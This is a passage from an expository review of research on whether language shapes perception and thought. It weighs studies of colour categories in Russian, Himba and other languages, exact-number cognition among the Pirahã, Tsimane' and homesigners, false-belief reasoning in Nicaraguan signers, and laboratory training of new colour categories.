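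Martinovic and colleagues raised a different objection. Equal steps on a colour scale don't guarantee equal difficulty, especially when shades differ mainly in lightness, as the two Russian blues do. On a background with a brightness of 43 units, squares of 6 and 10 are both much darker than the background, and their contrasts with it differ by only about 12%, which is close to the smallest difference people can see. Squares of 38 and 42 are also 4 units apart, but one has five times the contrast of the other. If people responded slowly to the darkest pairs, those pairs would have raised the average response time for colours on the same side of the border. Such differences in response time tend to be larger in people who respond slowly, and the Russian speakers were slower overall.

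To check, Martinovic and colleagues ran the matching task again with 15 of the 20 blues and 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. In Aberdeen they tested 17 Russian speakers and, for comparison, 18 English speakers. The Russian speakers averaged 734 milliseconds and were not reliably faster when the colours crossed the border. The team then tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow, who took about 567 milliseconds whether or not the colours crossed it.

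Neither experiment copied the original exactly. The Aberdeen group had grown up bilingual, mostly in the Baltic states, and both groups responded much faster than the Boston group, which may have left less time for words to affect their responses. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the interference conditions. Slow responses to dark blues could explain an advantage at the border, but they do not readily explain why rehearsing digits removed that advantage and remembering a grid did not. That pattern remains the best evidence that the words were involved, but it comes from a small experiment.

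When Martinovic and colleagues asked people to sort the blues, Russian speakers switched from one category to the other more sharply than the comparison group. But the Russian speakers' border moved when the researchers showed dark or light blues more often. In the Moscow experiment, the border between *goluboj* and green did not move in this way.

Greek makes a similar distinction between blues. Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026), in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, describe a study that recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they saw one colour repeatedly, with an occasional change. Greek speakers' brains responded more strongly than English speakers' to a change between the two blues, while both groups had similarly small responses to changes between two greens. Tomasello and colleagues also built a computer simulation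 of the brain areas involved. In it, two blues came to activate more distinct groups of simulated neurons if they had different labels, but not if they shared one. This is a possible mechanism, but the simulation cannot show that human brains use it.

### The right visual field

Other studies tried to link colour categories to the half of the brain that handles language, which in most people is mainly the left. Whatever people see to the right of where they are looking reaches the left half first, so if words affect colour perception, the effect should be larger for colours seen on the right.

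Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Richard Ivry tested this in 2006. Eleven people looked at the centre of a ring of twelve squares, one a different shade from the rest, and pressed a key to show whether the odd square was on the left or the right. They were faster when its colour had a different name from the others, such as a green among blues, but only when it was on the right. According to The Psychologist, this advantage disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time but remained when they did a spatial one. In 2008 the team reported the same pattern with silhouettes of cats and dogs.

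Other early results were less consistent. Štěpánková and Urbánek describe a 2007 study that found the effect on both sides, though more weakly on the left. A 2008 study of children found it on the right in those who knew their colour words and on the left in those still learning them.

In *Is there a lateralized category effect for color?*, Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner (2011) report ten later versions of the original experiments, run with 230 people in total. They controlled the colours on the screen carefully and used a naming task to find out where the categories actually lay. People were again faster when the odd square came from a different category, but by the same amount on both sides, so the experiments did not reproduce the effect's connection with the language half of the brain.

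Štěpánková and Urbánek reached a similar conclusion with 106 Czech students, using blue and purple in place of blue and green. The students responded slightly faster to squares on the left, whatever the colours, and the effect of the colour pair did not depend reliably on the side. Their evidence is weaker than Witzel and Gegenfurtner's because they took the border between blue and purple from a separate group of students, and some participants may have placed it elsewhere. Constable and Becker, in *Right Away*, report an early category effect on one side and a late one on the other. Timing might therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the result depends too much on the details of the experiment to support much theory.

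### Making the differences equal

The definition of categorical perception requires equal differences within and across categories, which are hard to find at the border between blue and green. According to Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, this border coincides with one of the axes along which the early visual system compares signals from the eye's colour receptors, and people are naturally more sensitive to colour differences there. They add that category effects at this border often disappear when researchers choose colours that are equally easy to tell apart.

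A stricter method is to measure the smallest difference a person can detect at each point on the colour circle. If colour words sharpened vision, people should detect smaller differences at category borders. Witzel and Gegenfurtner found no such improvement in later work. Roberson and colleagues found none among Korean speakers at a border that exists in Korean but not in English, although Korean speakers had an advantage there when the differences were easy to see.

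Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, compared detectable differences with larger ones around the whole colour circle. They measured how well people could detect small changes at 32 hues. In a separate task, seven people saw three colours in a row and judged which neighbouring pair differed more. After adjusting for how easily people could detect a change at each hue, the researchers found that differences looked larger than expected at four of the six category borders, mainly when the colours were far apart. The border between blue and purple was one of the exceptions.

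This fits poorly with a simple reading of the category adjustment model. People are least certain when two colours are barely distinguishable, so one might expect categories to matter most there. Perhaps they don't because shades that similar usually share a name, and near a border people are not sure which name applies. Also, Li and Nagai's participants were judging how large a difference looked, and Kay and Kempton showed that people readily use names for such judgements.

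Aizenman and colleagues tested whether the borders between colours stay in one place. Twenty people played a virtual reality game in which they struck approaching cubes with whichever of two coloured sabres better matched each cube's stripe. Neighbouring hues were equally easy to tell apart. When the range of hues became bluer or greener, the border between people's choices moved part of the way in the same direction, and the same happened with pink and purple. People making quick matches apparently rely heavily on the colours they have just seen. But the players did not have to name the colours, so the result does not show how fixed the meanings of "blue" and "green" are.

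The best recent evidence for a language effect comes from the Himba. In *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025) tested 43 Himba speakers and 43 English speakers in Britain with a ring of twelve squares like Gilbert's. The colours lay around the border between two Himba categories, *serandu* (which includes reds) and *burou* (which includes blues). English names for colours in this region include "purple", "lilac" and "pink", so every pair should have had two different English names. The researchers used a standard formula to make the colour differences similar.

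Himba speakers took 803 milliseconds when the colours had different Himba names and 850 when they had the same one, a gap of 47 milliseconds. For English speakers, the gap between the same pairs was 16. Since the Himba names meant nothing to them, those 16 milliseconds probably reflect differences in how easy the colours were to tell apart, and the other 31 are the best estimate of what the Himba categories added. Himba speakers were slower overall, which might have inflated their gap, but it was also larger as a proportion of their response time (about 6%, against 3%). When Wakui and colleagues compared nine people from each group who had similar speeds, the gap was 36 milliseconds for Himba speakers and 8 for English speakers.

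The study still has some weak points. The formula only approximates what people see, and the researchers assumed the English names instead of asking participants for them. They also tested the Himba in a tent with natural light and the British participants in a laboratory. The advantage was no larger on the right than on the left for either group.

Wakui and colleagues suggest that people may need colour words to form such categories but can later use the categories without the words. They cite LEW, a patient who had lost almost all ability to name colours but still treated colours from one category as more alike. His case is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which rehearsing digits removed the advantage. Both findings could be true if people have a nonverbal category and also use its name when they can, but no experiment here tests that directly.

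### What people can do without the word

In all these studies, people whose language lacked a distinction could still see it. English speakers in Boston placed the border between light and dark blue almost exactly where Russian speakers did, at 8.6 on the 20-step scale compared with 8.7, and they chose the matching square correctly 96.5% of the time. Himba speakers found the odd square in 96% of trials whether or not it had a different Himba name, though they took a few hundredths of a second longer when it did not. Winawer and colleagues argue that Russian speakers, unlike English speakers, "cannot avoid distinguishing" light from dark blue.

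A teacher would therefore have no trouble getting English-speaking students to see the Russian distinction, though getting them to notice it unprompted would probably take longer. But these are easy cases, because the experimenters chose colours that people could tell apart. We can infer little from them about teaching a difference like the one between male and female retinas, which doctors may not yet be able to see.

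Comparisons between groups also cannot show that language caused a difference, because speakers of different languages differ in schooling, surroundings and experience with computers. Winawer and colleagues thought the Russian speakers might have been slower because they had used computers less. Experiments that teach people new colour names can avoid this problem. Languages also change on their own, so researchers can sometimes study people who have learned a new distinction outside the laboratory.

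When Roberson tested the Himba, they used one word for green and blue and had no memory advantage at the border between the two. They have since had more contact with towns and acquired a word for green, *grine*, probably through the neighbouring Herero language. In Wakui and colleagues' experiment they were faster across that border, just as English speakers were. Learning the word may have produced the advantage. But the earlier test measured memory rather than speed, and everyone may be faster at that border because of how the eye works.

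In 2023 Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues compared 71 Tsimane' people in Bolivia who spoke only Tsimane' with 30 who had also learned Spanish. Those who spoke only Tsimane' used *yushñus* and *shandyes* more or less interchangeably for blue and green. Bilingual people, when speaking Tsimane', used *yushñus* for blue and *shandyes* for green, matching the Spanish *azul* and *verde*. They had given two existing words more precise meanings, one of Jakobson's ways to fill a gap, rather than borrowing the Spanish words.

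These bilingual speakers were adults, so people can evidently reorganise the colour words of their first language long after childhood. They may also have had more schooling or more contact with towns, and the researchers did not test the same people before and after they learned Spanish. Participants named colours but took no speed or memory test, so it is unknown whether the new meanings changed how quickly they could tell blue from green.

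## People whose languages lack words for exact numbers

In the colour studies, people could see the differences that their languages had no words for. Exact numbers are a harder case, because nobody can see at a glance whether a pile contains seventeen nuts or eighteen. People usually count them, but some languages have few or no words for counting.

People seem to have two ways of dealing with quantity without counting, and other animals share both. One precisely tracks up to three things, and the other gives a rough impression of larger sets (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013).

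Rough impressions lead to a recognisable pattern of errors. The standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how widely they spread, grows in proportion to the size of the set. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average answer, therefore stays about the same for every set size. If the coefficient is 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.6 for a set of four and 1.5 for a set of ten. Assuming that answers follow a bell curve and people round to the nearest whole number, they would be right about 60% of the time with four things and 26% with ten.

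When people count, the coefficient of variation instead shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the set size. For example, if someone has a 5% chance of skipping each item, the coefficient is about 0.11 for a set of four and 0.06 for a set of sixteen. Researchers can therefore use people's errors to work out whether they counted or estimated.

### Matching spools and balloons

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon, and nearly all of them speak only Pirahã. Gordon, in *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), described their language as having words for roughly one, roughly two and many. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, concluded that even these are not number words. When the researchers put spools of thread on a table one at a time, people used *hói* only for a single spool. When they started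 with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something like "few".

Gordon tested seven people, though most of his data came from four men. He laid out a row of batteries and asked each person to put down the same number. They were right about three quarters of the time, even with the largest sets. They did much worse when the row pointed away from them, or when he hid the objects after one second. But their average answers were close to the true numbers, and the coefficient of variation stayed near 0.15 for sets above three, much as it does when college students estimate, which suggests that they understood the task and were estimating. Gordon called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

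The case for determinism rested mainly on the simple row, which stays in plain view. Someone who fails to reproduce it may not grasp that seven and eight are different, whereas someone who fails with a hidden row may just have forgotten how long it was.

Frank and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 14 adults in another village, who matched spools with balloons. With a simple row, they were right on 54 of 56 trials. They were right on 24 of 56 when the row pointed away from them, and on the same number when the experimenter hid it behind a folder. When the experimenter dropped the spools one by one into a cup, they were right on 12 of 36. So they understood that a match had to be exact, but lost track of the quantity when they had to carry it across space or time. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface.

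Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, describes a third test, with 14 other Pirahã adults and the same materials. They got only 32 of 56 trials right with the simple row. With the turned and hidden rows they got 24 of 56 right on each, the same as in 2008. Everett thinks the most plausible explanation for the difference on the simple row is that Keren Madora, a linguist who had lived in the village Frank's team visited, had been teaching people there to count and had coined number words for them. Frank and colleagues did not know this, and Everett says he cannot be certain that it explains the difference.

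If he is right, the Pirahã results include an accidental teaching experiment, but the details suggest that practice helped more than the new words. People in that village answered with the three old words when Frank and colleagues asked how many spools they saw. New number words should also have helped most with the hidden row, but the two villages scored the same on it. Madora had also given people exercises in recognising quantities, which may have taught them to put one object beside another.

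### Culture or vocabulary

The Pirahã do not use money, units of measurement or ages in years, and Everett reports that they have shown little interest in adopting number words. Perhaps both the missing words and the test scores result from a way of life in which exact quantities rarely matter.

Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues addressed this problem in 2011 with four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures, called homesign. They held jobs and used money, according to Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense*. The researchers asked them to retell picture stories in which numbers mattered, such as one about ten sheep in a pen. According to Coppola and colleagues, homesigners hold up the right number of fingers for sets of up to three, but only roughly the right number for larger sets. They also could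 not reproduce a stack of chips after the researchers covered it, according to Discover.

So living among people who count is not enough to learn exact numbers. But the homesigners had no shared language at all, and the lack of number words may not explain their difficulty.

In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided both problems by comparing people within one society. The Tsimane' language has number words up to 100, but adults differ greatly in how many they know. Half of the 30 participants could count to between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40. Each participant had to match a line of pebbles, which the researchers lengthened after a correct answer and shortened after a mistake.

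When the two lines ran side by side, the high counters made no mistakes, while the low counters were right 70% of the time with more than five pebbles, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*. When the lines were at right angles, the low counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high counters after 28. People switched from exact answers to estimates at or below the highest number they could count to. For example, someone who could count to ten would start making mistakes at eight or nine, according to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*.

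Pitt and colleagues call this "unambiguous evidence" that language makes large exact number concepts possible. It is the best evidence available, but it is correlational. People who are good with quantities may learn more number words, and the researchers did not test whether teaching people to count higher would raise their limit.

The newest study, *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 speakers of Awetý in Brazil. An earlier description had said the language had five or ten number words, but all 12 speakers could count to exactly 20. They reproduced rows of up to 20 blocks with about 97% accuracy. When they heard a series of knocks and had to lay out a block for each, with the numbers in random order, they were 87.5% accurate, compared with 93% for speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. The samples were too small to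 show whether that difference was real. The researchers did not test sets larger than 20, so the study cannot show whether accuracy drops beyond the range of the speakers' number words.

### English speakers who cannot count

Researchers can also temporarily keep people from using number words. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, gave the spool and balloon tasks to 35 people from around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During each trial, they repeated radio news aloud as they heard it, which made counting very hard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the two Pirahã groups for comparison.

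| Task | Pirahã speakers, 2008 | Pirahã speakers, retest | English speakers repeating the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple row | 96% | 57% | 91% |
| Row with uneven gaps | 89% | not reported | 97% |
| Row pointing away | 43% | 43% | 86% |
| Hidden row | 43% | 43% | 84% |
| Spools dropped into a cup | 33% | not tested | 54% |

English speakers did well with the turned and hidden rows because they found other methods. Some remembered the row as several small groups, and some tried to line up the objects by eye. These methods helped little with the cup, since people never saw all the spools together. The coefficient of variation in the cup task stayed at about 0.14, which suggests that the English speakers were estimating.

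In a second experiment, 15 people did only the cup task. They were right 87% of the time when they repeated the news only while laying out balloons, and 66% of the time when they repeated it only while the spools went into the cup. Words evidently mattered most while people were first working out the quantity.

Repeating the news might simply have been distracting. To check, the researchers had 24 students remember either consonants or positions in a grid while they counted dots. They adjusted the difficulty for each student until both memory tasks disrupted a separate visual search equally. Students were right 72% of the time while remembering consonants and 86% while remembering positions. The coefficient of variation should fall as sets grow if people are counting, and it did so only when students were remembering positions. The experiment on Russian blues had found a similar contrast.

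### What a counting system supplies

Frank and colleagues argue that number words supply two things people need to keep track of exact quantities. The first is a routine for going through a set, such as saying the next word in a memorised list for each object. The second is a symbol that preserves the result, such as the last word they said.

A single label supplies neither. Suppose a teacher shows seven spools to someone who cannot count, and calls them "seven". If the learner's coefficient of variation is 0.15, their impressions of seven things have a standard deviation of about one, so they will often confuse seven with six or eight. They will probably take the word to mean "about seven". Something like this seems to have happened in Mundurukú, another Amazonian language, which has expressions for numbers up to five that its speakers use approximately. *Exact and approximate arithmetic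 in an Amazonian indigene group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) found that Mundurukú speakers could roughly compare and add large quantities, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

Having ten fingers to tally with, as everyone in these studies did, is not enough either. When Gordon showed one Pirahã man eight objects, the man held up five fingers, then eight, then ten. Awetý speakers count accurately on their fingers and toes because they go through them in a fixed order that matches their number words. Their expression for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", the one for twelve refers to a pair of toes, and the one for twenty means "our feet are complete".

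The way children learn number words also suggests that they learn a system. Tsimane' children learn what "one", "two", "three" and "four" mean in that order, then grasp all the other number words they know at about the same stage. Children in industrialised societies do the same at a younger age. In five studies of American children aged three to five, those who understood how counting gives the size of a set still made mistakes when making exact matches, but they did better than those who knew only a few number words.

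*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that Tsimane' learners could almost always recite more numbers than they could use to hand over a set of the right size. *Procedures and principles of number* reports that some Tsimane' people who could count sets correctly still had a poor understanding of basic principles of counting. The highest number a person could count to reliably predicted who would do well, but age and schooling did not.

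### Whether the concept comes first

Many researchers think words only help people store a concept they already have. The psychologists Charles Gallistel and Rochel Gelman, for example, propose that the system of natural numbers is a product of evolution (Spelke, 2017, *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*). Susan Carey, by contrast, argues that number words help children connect two nonverbal systems and so form a new concept.

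The English speakers knew what "exactly nine" means, but they still estimated when they could not use number words. Failing a memory test is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks the concept. The Pirahã might likewise understand exact quantities but be unable to remember them. In 2008 they matched simple rows almost perfectly, which supports this.

Brian Butterworth and colleagues offered further support in 2008 for the view that exact numbers develop without words. In their study, Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children from Melbourne. Frank and colleagues reply that the English speakers, aged four or five, got fewer than half of even simple problems such as 3 + 1 right. If none of the children were using exact numbers, the study cannot support that view.

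The Pirahã evidence has a similar limitation. A person can match a row by putting one balloon beside each spool, without thinking about the total. Frank and colleagues accept this, and credit the Pirahã with understanding that one object more or less spoils a match, but not with a mental representation of an exact number such as nine. The Pirahã in Everett's retest and some of the Tsimane' low counters had trouble even with the simple row.

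People probably don't need number words to understand that adding one thing changes a set. But nobody in these studies reliably kept track of exactly nine things that were out of sight without some kind of symbol. This storage problem matters because someone who cannot remember an exact count of nine cannot add four to it, or check whether nine goats went out and nine came back.

People can also use symbols other than words. Some calculate with a mental image of an abacus, and Edward Gibson, one of the Tsimane' researchers, suggests that fingers could also work. People can also add to the number words they grew up with. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes Amazonian peoples who have invented number expressions and borrowed Spanish ones as economic pressures have grown. The evidence supports a real limit on people who have no counting system, but it doesn't support linguistic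 determinism, because they can learn one.

### Words for what other people think

False-belief tasks provide another test. In a standard one, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then somebody moves it. The participant has to realise that the character will look in the old place.

Deaf children in Nicaragua began creating a sign language in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after a centre for special education in Managua brought them together. Children who arrived later learned the language from them and developed it further. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults from the first group used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. These adults also tended to fail a false-belief task that required very little language, although they had spent decades around other people. Over the next two years, some of them began using more mental-state signs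 and also improved at understanding false beliefs.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups because the same people changed. It also fits with Gagne and Coppola's *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017), a study of adult homesigners in Nicaragua. But Pyers and Senghas studied only a few signers, and besides learning verbs, those who improved may have had more conversations about what people think or learned new kinds of sentence.

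The kinds of sentences people understand may matter for reasoning about false beliefs. "Ana thinks the ball is in the box" can be true when the ball is somewhere else, so it lets people describe a belief separately from the facts. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and their understanding of such sentences both predicted how well they did on false-belief tasks, even when the tasks used as few words as possible.

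Other results are harder to explain this way. In *False belief understanding in deaf children*, Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024) found that children with cochlear implants did better than chance when they heard the story in words, but not on two nonverbal tasks, so their language had evidently not given them an understanding they could use in every task. Hearing infants typically pass a version that measures where they look by about the age of two, which suggests that some sensitivity to false beliefs comes before much language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which deaf people's sign language ability did not predict their performance on more advanced tasks, but also criticises how the researchers ran the tests. The case that words create the concept is therefore weaker for beliefs than for large exact numbers.

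### Showing a distinction and teaching a system

A teacher can show English speakers the two Russian blues side by side, but can't teach the difference between seventeen and eighteen nuts this way to a student who cannot count. The student has to learn a list of words in order, practise pairing each word with one object, and understand that the last word used gives the size of the set. Children in industrialised societies take two or three years to learn this. It gives them every number on the list, including those that nobody has ever demonstrated to them.

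Pointing at examples and naming them is therefore a poor way to teach some concepts, however many examples the teacher has. A teacher can identify such concepts by testing whether people succeed while everything is in view but fail once they have to remember or combine it. The Pirahã in the 2008 study showed this pattern, which suggests that they needed a better way to keep track of quantities rather than better perception. Doctors have the opposite problem with the retinal photographs, where the difficulty is seeing the difference at all. Some chess concepts may be closer to number, since they involve whole plans that no single position can show.

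## Teaching new colour categories in the laboratory

Experimenters who teach people a new colour category can randomly choose who gets the training, or test the same people before and after it, which researchers comparing speakers of different languages can't do.

### Which divisions are easy to learn

In the early 1970s Rosch taught new categories of colours and shapes to 162 Dani. Some of the colour categories had a focal colour in the middle, with similar shades on either side, and others had the focal colour at the edge. The Dani learned the first kind more easily. Even when the focal colour was at the edge, they tended to learn it sooner than the other shades and to pick it as the most typical. Rosch concluded that colour categories form around certain shades that stand out to everyone.

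She had also reported that the Dani learned names for focal colours more easily than names for other colours. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff could not reproduce this with the Berinmo, and tried again with the Himba. *Color categories* (2005), by Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues, describes how twelve Himba adults learned to pair eight coloured chips, four focal and four not, with pictures of cattle. They went through the set five times a day, and the experimenter corrected every mistake. All twelve learned the pairs within five days. They averaged 14.5 errors on each focal colour and 14.6 on each of the others. The Berinmo, who had paired colours with pictures of palm nuts, averaged 8.3 and 8.2. Yellow was the easiest focal colour for the Himba and the hardest for the Berinmo, which counts against the idea that the same colours stand out to everyone.

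The researchers also taught people where to divide a range of colours. The experimenter showed three chips from each side of a border, placing them on the left or right of a box. The learner then pointed to where each of 20 chips should go, and was corrected when wrong, until they had sorted the whole set without a mistake. The table gives the average number of errors before that point.

| Division taught | Himba speakers | Berinmo speakers | English speakers |
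|---|---|---|---|
| Blue from green | 10.4 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| One half of green from the other | 9.6 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Yellow from green | 9.5 | not reported | 3.6 |
| Himba *dumbu* from *burou* | 4.8 | not reported | 4.3 |

English speakers found it much easier to separate blue from green than to split green at an arbitrary point, but the Himba and the Berinmo, who each had one word for most greens and blues, did not. The Himba made about half as many errors when the border was one their own language marked, between *dumbu*, which covers yellows, beiges and some yellowish greens, and *burou*, which at the time covered most greens and blues.

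So people found it easiest to learn the divisions they already had words for, and the border between blue and green had no obvious natural advantage. But the samples were small. The Himba made 0.8 more errors on blue and green than on the two halves of green, with a margin of 4.3 either way, so the data do not quite rule out an advantage for blue and green as large as the English speakers' advantage of 3.1 errors. The similar Berinmo result makes such an advantage less likely. Rosch's finding about categories with a focal colour in the middle could still be right, since the sorting experiment did not test it.

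Lacking a word did not always make learning harder. English speakers separated *dumbu* from *burou* nearly as easily as yellow from green, perhaps because they could use a phrase such as "yellowish green" instead. The Himba, who do not have separate words for blue and green, learned to sort them after about ten mistakes.

### New borders inside an old colour

In 2002 Emre Özgen and Ian Davies tested whether learning to sort colours changes how they look. Over three days, they taught people to divide one familiar colour category into two. They then showed two colours in succession and asked whether they were the same or different. The trained people were more accurate when the colours came from opposite sides of the new border. In *Language, Learning, and Color Perception*, Özgen suggested that languages could change colour perception in the same way, through perceptual learning.

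But the first colour disappeared before people saw the second, so they could have told the two apart by remembering the first colour's category rather than by seeing the difference more sharply, as in the memory experiments with Berinmo speakers.

Zhou, Mo and colleagues (2010), in *Newly trained lexical categories produce lateralized categorical perception of color*, taught people new names for shades that had previously shared a name, such as two blues. They then had them search for an odd square among squares of a different shade. After training, people found the odd square faster on the right than on the left when its new name differed from that of the other squares. A control group that had the same experience with the colours and the task, but learned no new categories, did not show this effect, so familiarity alone cannot explain it.

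The effect is harder to interpret because it is a difference between right and left, and ten later experiments with ordinary colour words found no such difference. Zhou and colleagues' control group is good evidence that the new categories had some effect, but weak evidence that they made the colours look more different.

A follow-up study, *Short-term Trained Lexical Categories Cause a Shift of Color Categorical Perception* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2014), tested whether a new name would extend beyond the shade used to teach it. The researchers taught people to call one light blue *duān* and one dark blue *kěn*, two syllables with no meaning. They then tested four unnamed shades, one slightly lighter and one slightly darker than each of the two originals. After six rounds of training, people found the odd-coloured square faster when it was on the opposite side of the new colour boundary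 from the other squares, and this advantage was larger when the odd square appeared on the right.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that people can learn a whole category from one example. However, even before the training, when they called every shade "blue", people were faster at telling a light blue from a dark blue than at telling apart two shades from the same group. After training, only the side of the visual field with the larger advantage had changed. The learners apparently already grouped light and dark blue separately, so they may have learned names for existing categories rather than new categories.

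### Brain scans after two hours of training

In 2011 Veronica Kwok, Li-Hai Tan and colleagues reported that learning colour names had changed the structure of people's brains. According to Live Science's *New Way to Bulk Up Your Brain*, 19 adults learned made-up words for two greens and two blues. They listened to the names while looking at the colours, named colours that flashed on a screen, and judged whether a word and a colour matched. The training took 1 hour 48 minutes, split into five sessions over three days. Scans before and after showed an increase in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in a part of the left visual cortex involved in colour vision.

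A change within days is surprising but not absurd. *Rapid microstructural plasticity in the cortical semantic network*, a 2021 study, reports measurable changes after a single 40-minute language session. Adults who learn to juggle also show a temporary increase in grey matter in an area that responds to motion. In *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning* (2008), Driemeyer, Boyke and colleagues repeated their earlier study with 20 volunteers and found the increase again.

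Studies of language learning give more reason for doubt. *Neuroplasticity in adult second language learning*, a 2026 review, describes increases in grey matter in some studies, a decrease over a year of immersion in another, and no significant change in a randomised trial of an 11-week course for older adults. The researchers who found the decrease suggested that the brain had become more efficient. If both more and less grey matter can count as a sign of learning, either result is weak evidence of it. In *Second Language Learning in Older Adults*, changes in grey matter did not correlate with how much vocabulary people had learned.

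Even if the increase in Kwok's volunteers was real, the words may not have caused it. All 19 learned names for the colours, and Grandison, Sowden and colleagues (2016), in *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, point out that every training task used those names. Two hours of close attention to four similar colours might have had the same effect. I would not rely on this result until another team has repeated it with a group that practises on the colours without names.

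### Practice at seeing small differences

In three experiments, Grandison and colleagues tried to distinguish better colour vision from better use of categories. The first tested the effect of practice alone. Fifteen people looked at a fixed point while a circle appeared for an eighth of a second in the upper or lower right of their view. The two halves of the circle differed slightly in hue, and people had to say whether the line between them tilted left or right. A computer adjusted the hue difference based on their earlier answers until it had estimated their threshold, the smallest difference they could reliably use. Brightness varied randomly across the screen so that people couldn't use it as a clue.

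Everyone did this test with greens and blues in both positions. Each person then practised for eight days with only one colour in one position, for example green at the top, before repeating the full test.

Thresholds fell for the colour people had practised and for similar shades 2.5 steps away on the Munsell scale, a standard system for arranging colours. They did not fall reliably for the other colour, or for the practised colour in the other position.

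The learning did not carry over to a new position, so Grandison and colleagues think the change occurred fairly early in visual processing, though they accept that behaviour alone cannot locate it exactly. A better strategy, or a word for the colours, should have helped in both positions. The centres of the two circles were 9.9 degrees apart, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. In the first visual area of the cortex, cells that handle this part of the view each respond to a patch about half a degree wide, but in later areas the patches grow to 5.5 degrees and then to 20 degrees or more.

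The blues were at least 17.5 steps from the practised green, seven times as far as the similar greens, so the learning may have weakened with distance rather than stopped at the border between green and blue. The evidence that practice helped more with one colour than the other was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

### A new border without sharper vision

In the second experiment, Grandison and colleagues used Özgen and Davies's training to teach 24 people to divide green down the middle. People saw one green at a time and pressed a key to send it to the left or right of the screen, without being told the rule. Correctly sorted colours stayed on the screen, and wrongly sorted ones disappeared with a sound. The greens also varied in lightness, which people had to learn to ignore. Later they sorted colours with no others on the screen for comparison, until they got 25 in a row right.

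The training took most people about 40 minutes a day for three days. They sorted about 3,300 colours on average, counting those in a refresher on the fourth day. Then they did the threshold test, as did 25 people with no training.

If learning a category sharpens vision at its border, thresholds should be lowest there, not just lower overall. Suppose training lowers the threshold throughout green from 2 steps to 1.6. Two greens that are 4 steps apart then go from 2 thresholds apart to 2.5, whether or not the border lies between them. For the border to stand out, the threshold there would have to fall further, say to 1 step, which would put two greens 4 steps apart on opposite sides of it 4 thresholds apart.

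The trained group had lower thresholds than the control group in green, with no reliable difference in blue. But thresholds were no lower at the new border than on either side of it. The improvement in green is also uncertain, because the researchers did not test people before the training. A few days may be too short to sharpen vision at a border, but the threshold studies of ordinary colour words suggest that a lifetime of using the words does not sharpen it either.

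In the third experiment, 21 people had the same training and 25 had none. All of them then saw a coloured circle for a quarter of a second on a background of another colour, and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or right. In the green trials the two colours were five steps apart, and both groups were right about 98% of the time. Accuracy was already so high that sharper vision would have made little difference to it, so the researchers looked at speed.

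People without training took 472 milliseconds when both colours lay on the same side of the border and 491 when they lay on opposite sides. These people had never learned the border, so the colours themselves must have caused the difference. The slower pairs came from the middle of green, and people are often slower to tell colours apart near the best examples of a category. Equal steps on the Munsell scale may also look unequal.

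The trained group were also slower with pairs that crossed the border when the circle was on the left, but on the right they were equally fast with both kinds of pair. Grandison and colleagues call this an emerging category effect. The difference between the groups was statistically strong, but the training had only removed a disadvantage, and only on one side. Nobody became faster with pairs that crossed the new border than with pairs within a category.

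Grandison and colleagues suggest that people labelled the two greens when they had enough time and could see the colours easily, but could not in the threshold test. This fits the Russian experiment, in which rehearsing digits removed the advantage at the border between light and dark blue. But the two tests also differed in other ways, such as how long the colours stayed on the screen, how different they were and what background people's eyes had adjusted to. The training used keys rather than names, so learners must have made up any labels they used. Grandison and colleagues did not test for labelling with verbal interference, which would have been the most direct check. They also cite a study in which people who learned new categories of shapes showed an effect on the right, although they had apparently not learned names for the categories.

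### Early or late in the brain

If a new category changes vision, it should affect the brain's response soon after a colour appears, but later if it changes only how people decide. Researchers can time the response by recording electrical activity from the scalp. According to Grandison and colleagues, the early, sensory part occurs at around 125 milliseconds, and processes that might involve words occur from about 210 milliseconds onwards.

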